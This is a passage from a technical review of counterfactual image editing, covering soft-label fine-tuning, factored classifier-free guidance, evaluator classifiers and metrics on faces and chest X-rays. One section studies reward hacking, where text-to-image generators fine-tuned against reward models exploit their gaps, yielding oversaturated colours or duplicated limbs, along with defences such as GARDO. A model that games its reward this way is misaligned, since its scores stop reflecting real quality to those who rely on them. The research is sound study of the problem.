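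This explanation holds only if the objective scores every attribute after every intervention, as Xia and colleagues describe. But in the loss that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues print, each term scores only the attribute that the intervention just set. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which version the code uses.

The remedy changes the targets. An attribute keeps its hard label if the user intervened on it or if it lies downstream of the intervention in the causal graph. For every other attribute, the target is the probability that the predictor gave the original image. With the target at 0.65, the cross-entropy loss becomes

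$$-0.65\log q-0.35\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at exactly $q=0.65$. Pushing the probability to 0.95 now raises the loss from 0.65 to 1.08, so the optimiser has no reason to exaggerate the effusion. As the table shows, soft labels cut the rise in disease AUC after interventions on sex from 3.6 points to 0.3, and removed the 3.5-point rise in race AUC after interventions on disease. Effectiveness on the requested attribute barely changed.

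These AUCs still come from the same kind of predictor that the generator trained against. Two further tests by Xia and colleagues are more independent. They passed 1,000 test images and their edited versions through an existing public network and examined the component of its features that encodes race. With hard labels, editing sex or disease visibly shifted the images of White patients along that component, but the shift disappeared with soft labels.

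Another test is to train new predictors only on edited images and evaluate them on real ones. Hard-label edits of sex had a nearly perfect effectiveness AUC of 99.8, but a sex predictor trained on them reached only 79.6 on real X-rays, compared with 82.2 when trained on edits from the generator without fine-tuning. Soft labels raised this to 90.0, still below the 99.6 from training on real images. Soft labels did not improve the race predictor, which reached 81.2 when trained on soft-label race edits and 81.6 when trained on hard-label ones.

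Soft-label fine-tuning still uses a hard label for the requested attribute, so that attribute can still become too extreme. After disease interventions, the disease AUC is 98.1, again above the 94.2 on real X-rays. Soft labels also keep only the predictor's output steady. If a generator worsened the effusion and offset the change with a pattern elsewhere in the image, the predicted probability would stay at 0.65 and the loss would not change.

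### The same amplification without a predictor

Classifier-free guidance uses no external predictor, but it can amplify attributes in the same way. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, first released in 2025 as *Decoupled Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute this amplification to the use of a single guidance weight. They write the weight as $\omega$, which equals $1+w$ in Ho and Salimans's notation, so $\omega=1$ gives plain conditional generation.

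Consider a diffusion model that takes smile, sex and age as labels. To make the woman smile, the sampler needs all her labels: "smiling", "female" and "old". If the attributes are independent given the image, guidance targets

$$p(x)\;p(\text{smiling}\mid x)^{\omega}\;p(\text{female}\mid x)^{\omega}\;p(\text{old}\mid x)^{\omega}$$

The user wanted a larger exponent only on the smile, but every attribute gets one. If two smiling candidates differ only in apparent age, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "old", the age factor favours the older-looking face by 1.5 to 1 at $\omega=1$ and by 3.4 to 1 at $\omega=3$.

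Factored classifier-free guidance splits the attributes into $M$ groups and gives each its own weight:

$$\epsilon_{\text{FCFG}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+\sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega_m\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^{(m)})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

$\varnothing$ stands for blank labels, and $c^{(m)}$ contains the labels of group $m$ with all others blanked out. With only one group, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. For counterfactual images, the causal graph determines the groups. The affected group contains the attributes that the user sets and everything downstream of them, and has a high weight $\omega_{\text{aff}}$. The invariant group contains the rest and has a weight $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ close to 1. For example, if age causes grey hair and the user changes age, both attributes are in the affected group.

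In experiments on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, Xia and colleagues scored 1,000 edited faces per setting with a classifier they had not used to generate them. The table shows AUC in percent. "Global" means a weight of 3.0 on all three attributes, and "factored" means 3.0 on the requested attribute and 1.2 on the other two.

| Requested change | Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
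|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photographs) | | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.8 |
| Smiling | None ($\omega=1$) | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 |
| Smiling | Global | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| Smiling | Factored | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 |
| Male | None ($\omega=1$) | 86.6 | 91.8 | 79.8 |
| Male | Global | 98.2 | 99.2 | 90.2 |
| Male | Factored | 87.4 | 99.7 | 75.9 |
| Young | None ($\omega=1$) | 87.5 | 95.7 | 62.3 |
| Young | Global | 98.5 | 99.9 | 77.7 |
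| Young | Factored | 86.7 | 90.0 | 87.6 |

Under global guidance, requesting a smile raises the AUC for "young" from 78.6 to 90.3, and the unintended change is visible. In one example, a face that should only have started smiling also looks older, wears glasses and no longer resembles the same person. Factored guidance produces slightly more effective smiles and leaves the AUC for "young" at 77.6.

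Xia and colleagues count every rise above the unguided model as amplification, which slightly overstates it. The unguided model scores 78.6 for "young", below the 82.8 for real photographs, so the first few points of increase may only restore age cues that the generator had blurred. This comparison is rough because the edited faces come from a specially balanced sample. Even so, a score of 90.3 is too high to be explained by restored cues alone.

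Varying the weight gives the best evidence that it is responsible. When the requested change was a smile and $\omega_{\text{aff}}$ was fixed at 2.5, raising $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ in steps from 1.0 to 2.5 raised the AUC for "young" from 75.2 to 88.7, almost as high as the 89.3 under global guidance at the same strength. At $\omega_{\text{inv}}=1.5$ the AUC was 82.6, close to the value for real photographs. Xia and colleagues currently set the weight by trial, but it could reasonably be chosen to match the AUC for real photographs.

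Factored guidance can also err in the other direction, by weakening attributes it should leave alone. The largest losses in the table are for "male" when the request concerns age, down 5.7 points from the unguided model, and for "young" when it concerns sex, down 3.9. No other untouched attribute loses more than 1.5. "Male" and "young" are also the only pair in the collection with a notable correlation (−0.33). Xia and colleagues treat this correlation as dataset bias and model the attributes as independent, but the formula for each group still contains it. With the other labels blanked out, guidance towards "young" pushes towards everything that accompanies youth in these photographs, including feminine features. The losses fit this explanation, though Xia and colleagues did not test it. The results also suggest using a moderate weight, since at $\omega_{\text{aff}}=1.7$ a request to change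 age raised the AUC for "young" by 9.0 points and moved "male" by only 0.4.

On the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, the same weights of 3.0 and 1.2 changed AUC by these amounts, in points. The figure for untouched attributes is an average.

| Method | Sex edit: sex | Sex edit: untouched | Disease edit: disease | Disease edit: untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, hard labels | +7.4 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +5.1 |
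| Autoencoder, soft labels | +7.3 | +5.7 | +17.3 | +5.0 |
| Global guidance | +7.5 | +10.7 | +17.8 | +5.3 |
| Factored guidance | +7.6 | +0.6 | +18.8 | +0.6 |

The results for soft labels look much worse than in the 2024 experiments, where the untouched attributes stayed within half a point of real X-rays. Different baselines probably explain some of the gap. The 2024 figures measure change from real images, whereas Xia and colleagues measure it from unguided generation in 2026. If unguided images show race less clearly than real ones do, a method that restores the real level is penalized. The comparison does show that factored guidance stays closest to the unguided model, though this is not quite the same as staying closest to the patient's real X-ray.

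A third collection consists of mammograms, some of which contain circular skin markers. The diffusion model takes "marker" and "breast density" as labels. When asked to change the density, the model added extra circles to the breast under global guidance but left the circles as they were under factored guidance.

The method needs labelled attributes and a causal graph, and it can't discover either. It takes three network evaluations per denoising step instead of two. It also gives the network labels with only some attributes blanked, although training blanked either all of them or none. Xia and colleagues saw no systematic artefacts from this mismatch but expect it to matter more with many groups or high weights.

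### Reward models and reward hacking

A text-to-image generator rarely has a causal graph to violate. People fine-tune it with a reward model, a guiding predictor that scores how attractive an image is or how well it matches the prompt. In the reinforcement-learning method that many recent systems use, the generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image $x^i$ gets an advantage

$$A^i=\frac{\tilde R(x^i)-\text{mean}(\tilde R)}{\text{std}(\tilde R)}$$

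where $\tilde R$ is the reward model's score. The update makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps up the pressure after the real gains have run out. Once every image in a group meets the request, with scores between 0.98 and 0.99, those last differences drive the update as hard as the large ones did at the start.

This method uses only the reward model's scores, not its gradient. Without the gradient, it should be harder to assemble a faint pattern across thousands of pixels, and easier to exploit features that the generator already varies, such as colour and composition. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) cites earlier work with a similar hypothesis, that methods with access to reward gradients are more prone to reward hacking.

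He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, adopt a formal definition of the failure. Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average reward $R$ of the images that a generator $\pi$ produces, let $\tilde R$ be the proxy used for training and $R$ the true reward, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the generator before fine-tuning. The proxy is hackable if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\tilde R)$$

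The definition is met when at least one generator that achieves the highest possible proxy score has a lower true reward than the initial generator. It describes the proxy rather than any particular training run, which may stop before it does harm. Applying it also requires the true reward, but nobody has a formula for that, so experimenters rely on other metrics and visual inspection instead.

He and colleagues give an example in which a model is prompted for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it, and the reward comes from software that reads text in images. Standard reinforcement learning raises the reward but produces noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. Because the reward depends only on the lettering, fine-tuning can degrade the rest of the image without lowering the reward.

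### Which rewards lead to which faults

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-to-image model, Janus-Pro-1B, for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards and tracked other metrics.

- **HPS**, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. Objects became less accurate, and the images matched their prompts less well. Soon after 1,200 steps the metrics collapsed.
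- **Grounding DINO**, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, led to simple scenes centred on the objects. Scores for aesthetics and human preference fell.
- **ORM**, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image fits its prompt, had much the same effect as the detector.
- **HPS and Grounding DINO together** gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained oversaturated.

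Artefacts appeared in images under every reward, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one with such an artefact and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Sound image higher | Artefact higher | Tie |
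|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| Grounding DINO | 58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

The predictors have similar accuracies but fail in different ways. Grounding DINO usually gives both images the same score, so the generator receives no penalty for a mangled limb. HPS always scores one image higher, but it picks the undamaged one only about half the time. Aesthetic Score, a predictor built on CLIP features, scores the damaged image higher more often than not, so training a generator to raise this score could encourage artefacts.

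It is less certain that these runs meet the formal definition, because every fine-tuned model beat the original Janus-Pro-1B on all three criteria of the WISE benchmark: consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training with HPS, for instance, raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. If WISE came close to the true reward, fine-tuning would have improved the generator despite the extra limbs. The falling metrics and visible damage show that each reward is incomplete, but not that users would have preferred the original model.

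### GARDO's selective penalty

The standard defence against reward hacking is a penalty for moving away from the original generator, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of fine-tuning is

$$p^*(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde R(x)/\beta\big)$$

If the reward is a classifier's log-probability, this equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{1/\beta}$, the distribution that classifier guidance is meant to sample from at a scale of $1/\beta$. A weak penalty therefore carries the same risk as a high guidance scale.

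Suppose a noisy storefront image has a reading score of 0.9, a clean one has 0.8, and the original generator produces the clean one a thousand times as often. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference in reward multiplies the noisy image's relative probability by $e^{1}\approx2.7$, so the clean image remains far more likely. At $\beta=0.01$, the factor is $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$, and the noisy image becomes 22 times as likely as the clean one. But a strong penalty (a large $\beta$) also limits the probability of images whose high scores are correct, which the original generator may rarely have produced.

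GARDO applies the penalty only to images whose training reward looks unreliable. For each image in a batch, it computes the share of the other images that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share the image beats on two auxiliary reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A noisy storefront image might beat 90% of the batch on readable text but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary scores, a gap of 0.65. A clean storefront image that beats 70% on text and 60% and 70% on the auxiliary scores has a gap of 0.05. GARDO penalizes the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps and trains on the rest without the penalty.

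GARDO also periodically replaces the reference generator with a recent copy of the one in training, so that the penalty doesn't pull good images back towards an outdated model. It increases the advantage of images that are both good and unlike the others, because reward hacking often reduces variety, which scores for single images don't measure.

He and colleagues demonstrate the trade-off on a toy problem, a small diffusion model whose samples should cover several clusters of high reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward under a strong penalty and collapsed onto a few clusters under a weak one. GARDO reached the maximum reward and covered all the clusters. For text-to-image models, they report that GARDO reduced reward hacking and increased variety across several training rewards, as measured by metrics not used in training, without slowing learning.

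The gate works only if the auxiliary models give low scores to the faults that the training reward misses. They may not, since Aesthetic Score preferred the damaged image in 118 of 202 image pairs from Hong and colleagues. The gate could well catch a blurred storefront but miss a duplicated arm. If that happens often enough, the reference generator will itself produce duplicated arms after its next update, and the penalty will no longer discourage them.

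### Telling the causes apart

Correlation, amplification and a gap in the reward can all produce a visibly wrong image, but they need different repairs. Someone with labelled attributes can distinguish correlation from amplification by editing in both directions. In the photograph collection where young people smile more often, this means adding smiles to some faces, removing them from others, and grouping the results by the person's original age. If the editor follows the correlation, faces that gain a smile look younger and faces that lose one look older, whatever their original age. Amplification makes old faces look older and young faces look younger, whether a smile was added or removed. It therefore raises the AUC for age, whereas following the correlation tends to lower it.

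Balancing the training images removes the correlation but would not stop amplification. Xia and colleagues attribute amplification to the training process and contrast it with shortcuts that come mainly from the data. A balanced dataset still contains mild effusions, and training with hard labels would still push the generator to make them severe.

Labelled attributes may not reveal a gap in the reward if the relevant feature, such as the number of arms, was never labelled. Closing the gap requires a score that responds to the missing quality. Hong and colleagues built one, ArtifactReward, from a vision-language model and about 200 example images. It scored the image without artifacts higher in 161 of their 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS during training raised realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

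## Testing the images with a separately trained evaluator

A shortcut raises the guiding predictor's score by definition, so that score cannot be used to detect it. A second classifier that was not used to make the images may reveal it. This test assumes that tiny adversarial changes are specific to one network, as Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) state in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. Another classifier should be unaffected by them but still recognise a real smile. Many papers call this separate evaluator an oracle or pseudo-oracle, although it can make mistakes like any other network.

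Suppose an editor tries to add smiles to 1,000 photographs of unsmiling people. The guiding predictor classifies 970 of the results as smiling, and the evaluator classifies 620 as smiling. The number of real smiles may be higher or lower than 620, depending on the evaluator's mistakes.

### Choosing the evaluator's data and architecture

The easiest evaluator to build has the same architecture as the guiding predictor and is trained on the same images, but from new random starting weights. Hvilshøj and colleagues used this kind of evaluator. The second network may not share the first one's quirks, but both can still learn the same spurious cue, such as apparent age.

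The evaluator's training images should therefore lack the correlations that the guiding predictor might have used. One way to do this is to split the images by the correlated attribute. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test RadCF, an editor that can add or remove a pleural effusion in an X-ray. Patients with a severe effusion often cannot stand, so hospitals tend to X-ray them lying down, from front to back, while most other patients stand and face the detector. A classifier trained on both views can use the view as evidence of disease. Xing and colleagues trained one effusion evaluator per view and matched each edited X-ray to an evaluator by its apparent view, because an editor sometimes changes the view by accident. They also tested only on patients who were not in the evaluators' training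 set, so no evaluator could recognise a patient's anatomy and recall the label.

Training the evaluator on images from another source also breaks correlations, but may make it less accurate. Xing and colleagues tested six public effusion classifiers on NIH-14, a large American collection of chest X-rays. The one trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, had an AUC of 0.756, while the others ranged from 0.823 to 0.864.

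An evaluator with a different architecture gives some protection against shared quirks. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) uses a committee of classifiers with different designs, including an early convolutional network (AlexNet), a modern one (ConvNeXt) and a transformer (Swin), because any single classifier makes mistakes. All of them were trained on ImageNet, however, so they differ much more in architecture than in training data.

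### Setting the threshold and measuring the error

An evaluator usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. The obvious threshold of 0.5 can be a bad choice. For each public classifier, Xing and colleagues picked the threshold that maximised the sum of its sensitivity (the share of real positives it accepts) and its specificity (the share of real negatives it rejects). These thresholds ranged from 0.101 to 0.757. If they had used 0.5 for all six classifiers, differences in how the networks scale their outputs would have looked like differences between the edited images.

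The error rates have to be measured on real images that were not used to train the evaluator or set the threshold. On BRAX, a Brazilian collection, the effusion evaluator for patients lying down had an AUC of 0.807 on the validation images that Xing and colleagues used to select it, but only 0.663 on the test images. Both figures are uncertain because few X-rays in BRAX show an effusion, but an evaluator this weak provides little information about individual edits.

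Filtering the test images can also make an evaluator look better than it is. BRAX has unreliable labels for medical devices such as tubes, so Xing and colleagues removed every X-ray on which a device classifier was less than 85% confident. The filter removed about a quarter of the images, probably including many that are hard to read. Edited images can be hard to read too, so the evaluator may make more mistakes on them than on the filtered test set.

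The two kinds of error need to be reported separately because their effect depends on the request. A false acceptance makes the editor look better than it is when the request is to add a smile, and worse when the request is to remove one.

### Estimating how many edits worked

Let $a$ be the share of real positives that the evaluator accepts, $b$ the share of real negatives that it accepts and $r$ the share of edited images that it accepts. If a share $g$ of the edits really worked, then

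$$r=a\,g+b\,(1-g),\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

Suppose the smile evaluator accepts 94% of real smiling faces, 5% of real unsmiling ones, and 62% of 1,000 generated images. If $g$ is the fraction of generated images that show a smile, solving $0.94g+0.05(1-g)=0.62$ gives $g=0.64$, or 640 images. The evaluator accepts 602 of these and misses 38. It also accepts 18 of the 360 images without a smile, for a total of 620.

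With 1,000 edits, $r$ has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by $a-b=0.89$ gives a standard error of 1.7 points for $g$, so its 95% interval runs from about 61% to 67%. If the rates $a$ and $b$ come from 500 real images each, the interval widens to about 60% to 68%.

Dividing by $a-b$ is a good reason to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That threshold also has the largest $a-b$, which keeps the error in $g$ small. For the CheXpert-trained effusion classifier, $a-b$ is only 0.38 at the best threshold, so the formula multiplies the sampling error by 2.6.

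The formula can also reveal a problem with the guiding predictor's score. If the guiding predictor has the same error rates on real photographs, its 970 acceptances give $g=1.03$, which is impossible because no mixture of ordinary smiling and unsmiling photographs would be accepted that often. The edited images must differ from both kinds, perhaps through exaggerated smiles or an adversarial pattern.

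The estimate of 640 assumes that the evaluator accepts failed edits as rarely as ordinary photographs of unsmiling people. It may accept failed edits more often, because an optimiser has pushed them towards "smiling" on another network. If it accepts 30% of them instead of 5%, the same 620 acceptances give $g=0.50$. The formula also assumes that the evaluator accepts successful edits as often as real smiles. If the edited smiles are fainter than natural ones, it will miss more of them, and 640 will be too low.

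### Measures with similar names

The two totals, 970 and 620, do not show how often the networks agree on individual images. The number of edits that both accept could be anywhere from 590 to 620, so each network's result should be recorded for every image. Suppose 610 edits are accepted by both networks, 360 by only the guiding predictor, 10 by only the evaluator, and 20 by neither. Suppose also that the guiding predictor classified all the original photographs as unsmiling.

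| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Smile example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target Accuracy (Väth and colleagues) | Guiding predictor gives the target class | All edits | 97.0% |
| Oracle score (Hvilshøj and colleagues) | Both networks give the same class | Edits that changed the guiding predictor's verdict | 62.9% |
| Oracle score (Väth and colleagues) | Both networks give the same class | All edits | 63.0% |
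| Oracle Target Accuracy (Väth and colleagues) | Evaluator gives the target class | All edits | 62.0% |

The two versions of the oracle score use the same formula, but one includes all edits, while Hvilshøj and colleagues leave out those that didn't change the guiding predictor's output. Calling the first version the "agreement score" avoids confusion.

The last three figures are close here, but the agreement score can be badly misleading. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would have a Target Accuracy of 0%. The evaluator would wrongly accept about 5% of the photographs and agree with the guiding predictor on the rest, so the agreement score would be about 95%. Väth and colleagues rejected the agreement score because it does not depend on which class the networks agree on, and they recommend Oracle Target Accuracy instead.

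The oracle score has a related problem when there are more than two classes. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe it as the share of edits that both networks assign to the target class, but their formula counts every edit on which the networks agree. If an edit is meant to turn a handwritten 7 into a 9 and both networks classify the result as a 4, it still counts as a success.

Reports should also state the share of edits that changed the guiding predictor's classification, because the oracle score is calculated only on those edits. A method can have an excellent score even if it changes the classification of only a few images. In one of Hvilshøj and colleagues' experiments, an editor changed the classification of 81.1% of faces and had an oracle score of 32.8%, so only 26.6% of all its edits succeeded on both networks.

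### Tiny changes that another network accepts

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three editors to find out which measures favour adversarial changes. The first follows the classifier's gradient and penalises the size of the change, which leads to tiny, unrealistic edits. The second adds guidance from an autoencoder, but its edits look about as unrealistic. The third uses an invertible network that both classifies and generates images, and makes larger, more realistic changes.

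On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FID rated the tiny edits as more realistic than those from the invertible network, with scores of 50.2 and 90.7. (This version of FID used a small digit classifier in place of Inception-v3.) The oracle score put the editors in the right order:

| Editor | MNIST, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | Makeup on CelebA-HQ faces |
|---|---|---|---|
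| Gradient only | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.8% |
| Gradient and autoencoder | 37.7% | 38.5% | 32.8% |
| Invertible network | 93.1% | 91.9% | 89.9% |

The two MNIST columns give scores for the same edited digits. Hvilshøj and colleagues only rescaled the pixel values and retrained the evaluator to match, yet the gradient-only editor's score fell by 25 points, although the order of the editors did not change. They also trained ten evaluators from different starting weights and found that the differences between the editors remained statistically significant, though all ten evaluators had the same architecture.

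For makeup, the evaluator accepted 82.8% of the tiny changes, only seven points less than for the realistic ones, so a score above 80% does not prove that a change is visible. The comparison also favours the gradient-only editor, because it attacked a convolutional network with the same architecture as the evaluator, while the invertible network used its own, quite different classifier.

### Comparing the gap with a control

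In the smile example, the two networks' acceptance rates differ by 35 percentage points. Part of this gap could come from ordinary disagreement between classifiers, or from damage the editor does to every photograph. Testing both networks on real smiling photographs shows how much they normally disagree, and running the editor without guidance shows the effect of the rest of the process.

In *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie compared DiME, a diffusion-based editor, with a control that noised and denoised the images without guidance. DiME changed the classifier's prediction on 97.9% of the images, and the control changed it on 8.6%.

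The same control can improve the estimate of $g$. Suppose the evaluator accepts 5% of unsmiling photographs and 94% of smiling ones before they pass through the unguided editor, and 7% and 88% afterwards. Using the second pair of rates raises the estimate from 0.64 to 0.68, because they account for the real smiles that the editor's blurring made hard to recognise.

Väth and colleagues used an untrained network as a control. They took 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes and steered each photograph towards a related class, such as from cheetah to leopard. Each of seven networks served in turn as the guiding predictor, and the committee judged the results. The table shows results for plain training-free guidance, calculated from their main figures and the differences they report. LPIPS measures how different two images look, using another network's features.

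| Guiding predictor | Target Accuracy | Oracle Target Accuracy, lowest to highest | LPIPS from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98% | 3–10% | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt | 83% | 1–20% | 0.25 |
| Swin | 71% | 1–28% | 0.25 |
| SimCLR (largely trained without labels) | 57% | 1–3% | 0.33 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 95% | 5–30% | 0.30 |
| Adversarially robust classifier | 84% | 65–76% | 0.38 |
| Untrained network | 0% | 0–4% | 0.22 |

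AlexNet accepted 98% of the images it had guided, but no other network accepted more than 10% of them. Väth and colleagues conclude that most of the images guided by ordinary classifiers are adversarial. The control supports this for ConvNeXt and Swin, whose images were only 0.03 further from the originals than those guided by an untrained network. Most of the visible difference in these images therefore came from noising and denoising. The evidence is weaker for SimCLR, whose images changed more. A rejected image may contain an invisible pattern, but it may also show half a leopard or a visible change of the wrong kind.

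Evaluator errors explain little of the gap. The adversarially robust classifier was the strictest evaluator and accepted 3% of AlexNet's images. Its accuracy on real ImageNet photographs is 57.9%, so it would have missed many real leopards, but perfect edits should still have scored far above 3%.

The untrained network was most informative in a second version of the experiment, where Väth and colleagues blended the guiding predictor's gradient with that of an adversarially robust classifier. The committee then accepted many more of AlexNet's images (32–43%), but it also accepted 14–23% of the images made with the untrained network. The untrained network's gradient contains no information about leopards, so the robust classifier must have produced those changes. Measured against this control, AlexNet's advantage was between 11 and 25 percentage points, depending on the evaluator. Väth and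 colleagues suggest discarding every image that the guiding predictor itself rejects, which would remove all the untrained network's images.

The choice of requests also affects the results. When Väth and colleagues replaced the related targets with distant ones, such as turning an animal into a landscape, the share of images guided by the noise-trained classifier that ConvNeXt accepted fell from 57% to 22%. An average over all requests would depend mostly on how many were easy and how many were hard.

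### Attributes that should have stayed the same

The evaluator may correctly recognise a smile on a face that the edit has also aged by twenty years. Finding such changes requires evaluators for other attributes. Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score, which compares an evaluator's output before and after the edit. For an attribute $l$ with evaluator $o_l$, it is

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l=\frac1{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}d_{JS}\big[o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(\tilde x)\big]$$

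where $X$ is the set of original images and $\tilde x$ is the edited version of $x$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{JS}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. It is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from their midpoint, $\tfrac12(P+Q)$. If the probability of "old" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is only 0.007 bits.

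A good edit should score high on the requested attribute and low on unrelated ones. The score does not show the direction of a change, so removing a smile counts as much as adding one, and the score needs to be used alongside Oracle Target Accuracy. It also cannot detect changes to unlabelled attributes.

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the Label Variation Score on FakeMNIST, a version of MNIST with random labels, each encoded in ten pixels at the top left of the image. A correct edit changes those pixels and leaves the digit alone. The invertible network did this, scoring high on the label and zero on the digit. The gradient-only editor also altered the digit, which the Label Variation Score detected. The oracle score depends only on the requested label, so the same editor still scored 88.3% on it.

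For the face images, the request was to add or remove makeup. The invertible network also changed the evaluators' outputs for "lipstick" and "attractive", but had little effect on "smiling". A person has to decide which of these changes are acceptable, because some may be part of the request. Lipstick, for example, is a kind of makeup.

Jeanneret and colleagues offer a measure for another purpose, the Correlation Difference. They want edits to reveal which correlations a classifier has learned, so they reward an editor for reproducing the correlations in the dataset. A simpler measure, the mean number of attributes changed, would penalise the editor for this.

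Let $c_{q,a}$ be the correlation in the dataset between the requested attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$. An evaluator reads both attributes before and after each edit and records each change as −1, 0 or 1. The correlation between these changes is $c^M_{q,a}$, and the measure adds up the differences:

$$\mathrm{CD}_q=\sum_a\big|c_{q,a}-c^M_{q,a}\big|$$

The two correlations are comparable because the correlation between two attributes equals the correlation between their differences across random pairs of images. Using changes also reduces the effect of evaluator errors, since an error that is the same before and after the edit cancels out.

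For a user who wants only a smile, a low Correlation Difference can be a bad sign. In the imaginary collection where 80% of young people and 20% of old people smile, the correlation between smiling and youth is 0.6. An editor that changes age independently of the smile has an edit correlation of 0, which adds 0.6 to the measure. An editor that makes faces younger as it adds smiles can have an edit correlation of 0.6, which adds nothing. Someone who wants to preserve age should compare the edit correlation with zero instead.

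In Jeanneret and colleagues' experiment, DiME changed an average of 3.72 attributes per smile edit, compared with 4.63 for DiVE, an older method. The two methods had almost equal Correlation Differences, at 2.30 and 2.33. The researchers conclude that the count of changed attributes had overstated DiME's advantage.

### Several evaluators, one of them untouched

Developers often use an evaluator to choose settings such as the guidance scale, which makes the evaluator part of what they optimise. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 measurements will be about 3 points too high on average, even if no setting exploits the evaluator. If some settings exploit it, the error will be larger. A developer should therefore keep at least one evaluator out of all tuning and use it only on the finished system.

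Xing and colleagues show how much the choice of evaluator matters. They used their six public classifiers to evaluate effusion edits on NIH-14 from seven editors or versions of editors. One competing method was an autoencoder with counterfactual fine-tuning against five frozen classifiers. The last two columns give the share of edits that changed the evaluator's prediction.

| Evaluator | Threshold | AUC | RadCF | Fine-tuned autoencoder |
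|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision, all data | 0.317 | 0.852 | 45.0% | 67.3% |
| TorchXRayVision, CheXpert | 0.757 | 0.756 | 32.0% | 66.6% |
| TorchXRayVision, NIH | 0.507 | 0.823 | 41.6% | 69.6% |
| TorchXRayVision, ResNet-50 | 0.103 | 0.864 | 47.2% | 76.6% |
| CheXzero | 0.496 | 0.864 | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| RAD-DINO with a linear classifier | 0.101 | 0.853 | 47.2% | 69.1% |

RadCF's success rate on the same images varies by 15 points depending on the evaluator, and it is lowest with the weakest one. Xing and colleagues conclude that a single success rate is meaningful only relative to the evaluator used.

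The ranking of the editors is much more stable. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.949 across the evaluators. Xing and colleagues write that every evaluator gives the same ranking, but two of the six swap the fourth and fifth editors, which are scored less than a point apart by both evaluators. This swap is the only reason the average is below 1. The evidence covers only effusion, since a single public evaluator rescored view, sex and age.

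Xing and colleagues also describe RadCF as consistently at the top, although the fine-tuned autoencoder beats it under all six evaluators. They point out that the autoencoder had the advantage of training on an effectiveness signal. It succeeded on 99.1% of edits under their own evaluator and 63–77% under the public ones. RadCF, which had no such training, also dropped, from 65.9% to 32–47%. The comparison is rough because the scoring methods differ, but it gives no clear sign that the autoencoder's drop came from a shortcut learned in fine-tuning.

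The problem is clearer in the other attributes. After the autoencoder's effusion edits, the evaluator still predicted the patient's original sex in 77.1% of cases, compared with 96.8% for RadCF. The average error in apparent age was 14.7 years, compared with 5.8 for RadCF and 5.1 on real X-rays. The autoencoder scored best on effusion with six evaluators that had no part in its training, even though its edits changed much else about the patient.

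These success rates should not go into the formula for $g$. The evaluators accept 22–31% of real X-rays without an effusion, yet the least effective editor has a success rate of only 1–2%. The rates must therefore count only X-rays whose classification changes after the edit, which excludes those the evaluator wrongly accepts both before and after.

Separation is also needed when edited images are used to test or repair another classifier. Xing and colleagues trained effusion classifiers on data in which the X-ray's view predicted the disease to varying degrees, then edited only the view of each test image. As the correlation between view and disease grew, the share of diagnoses changed by the edit rose from 11% to 47%. As a control, they mirrored the original images, shifted them slightly or altered their colours, and the effect of these changes did not grow with the correlation.

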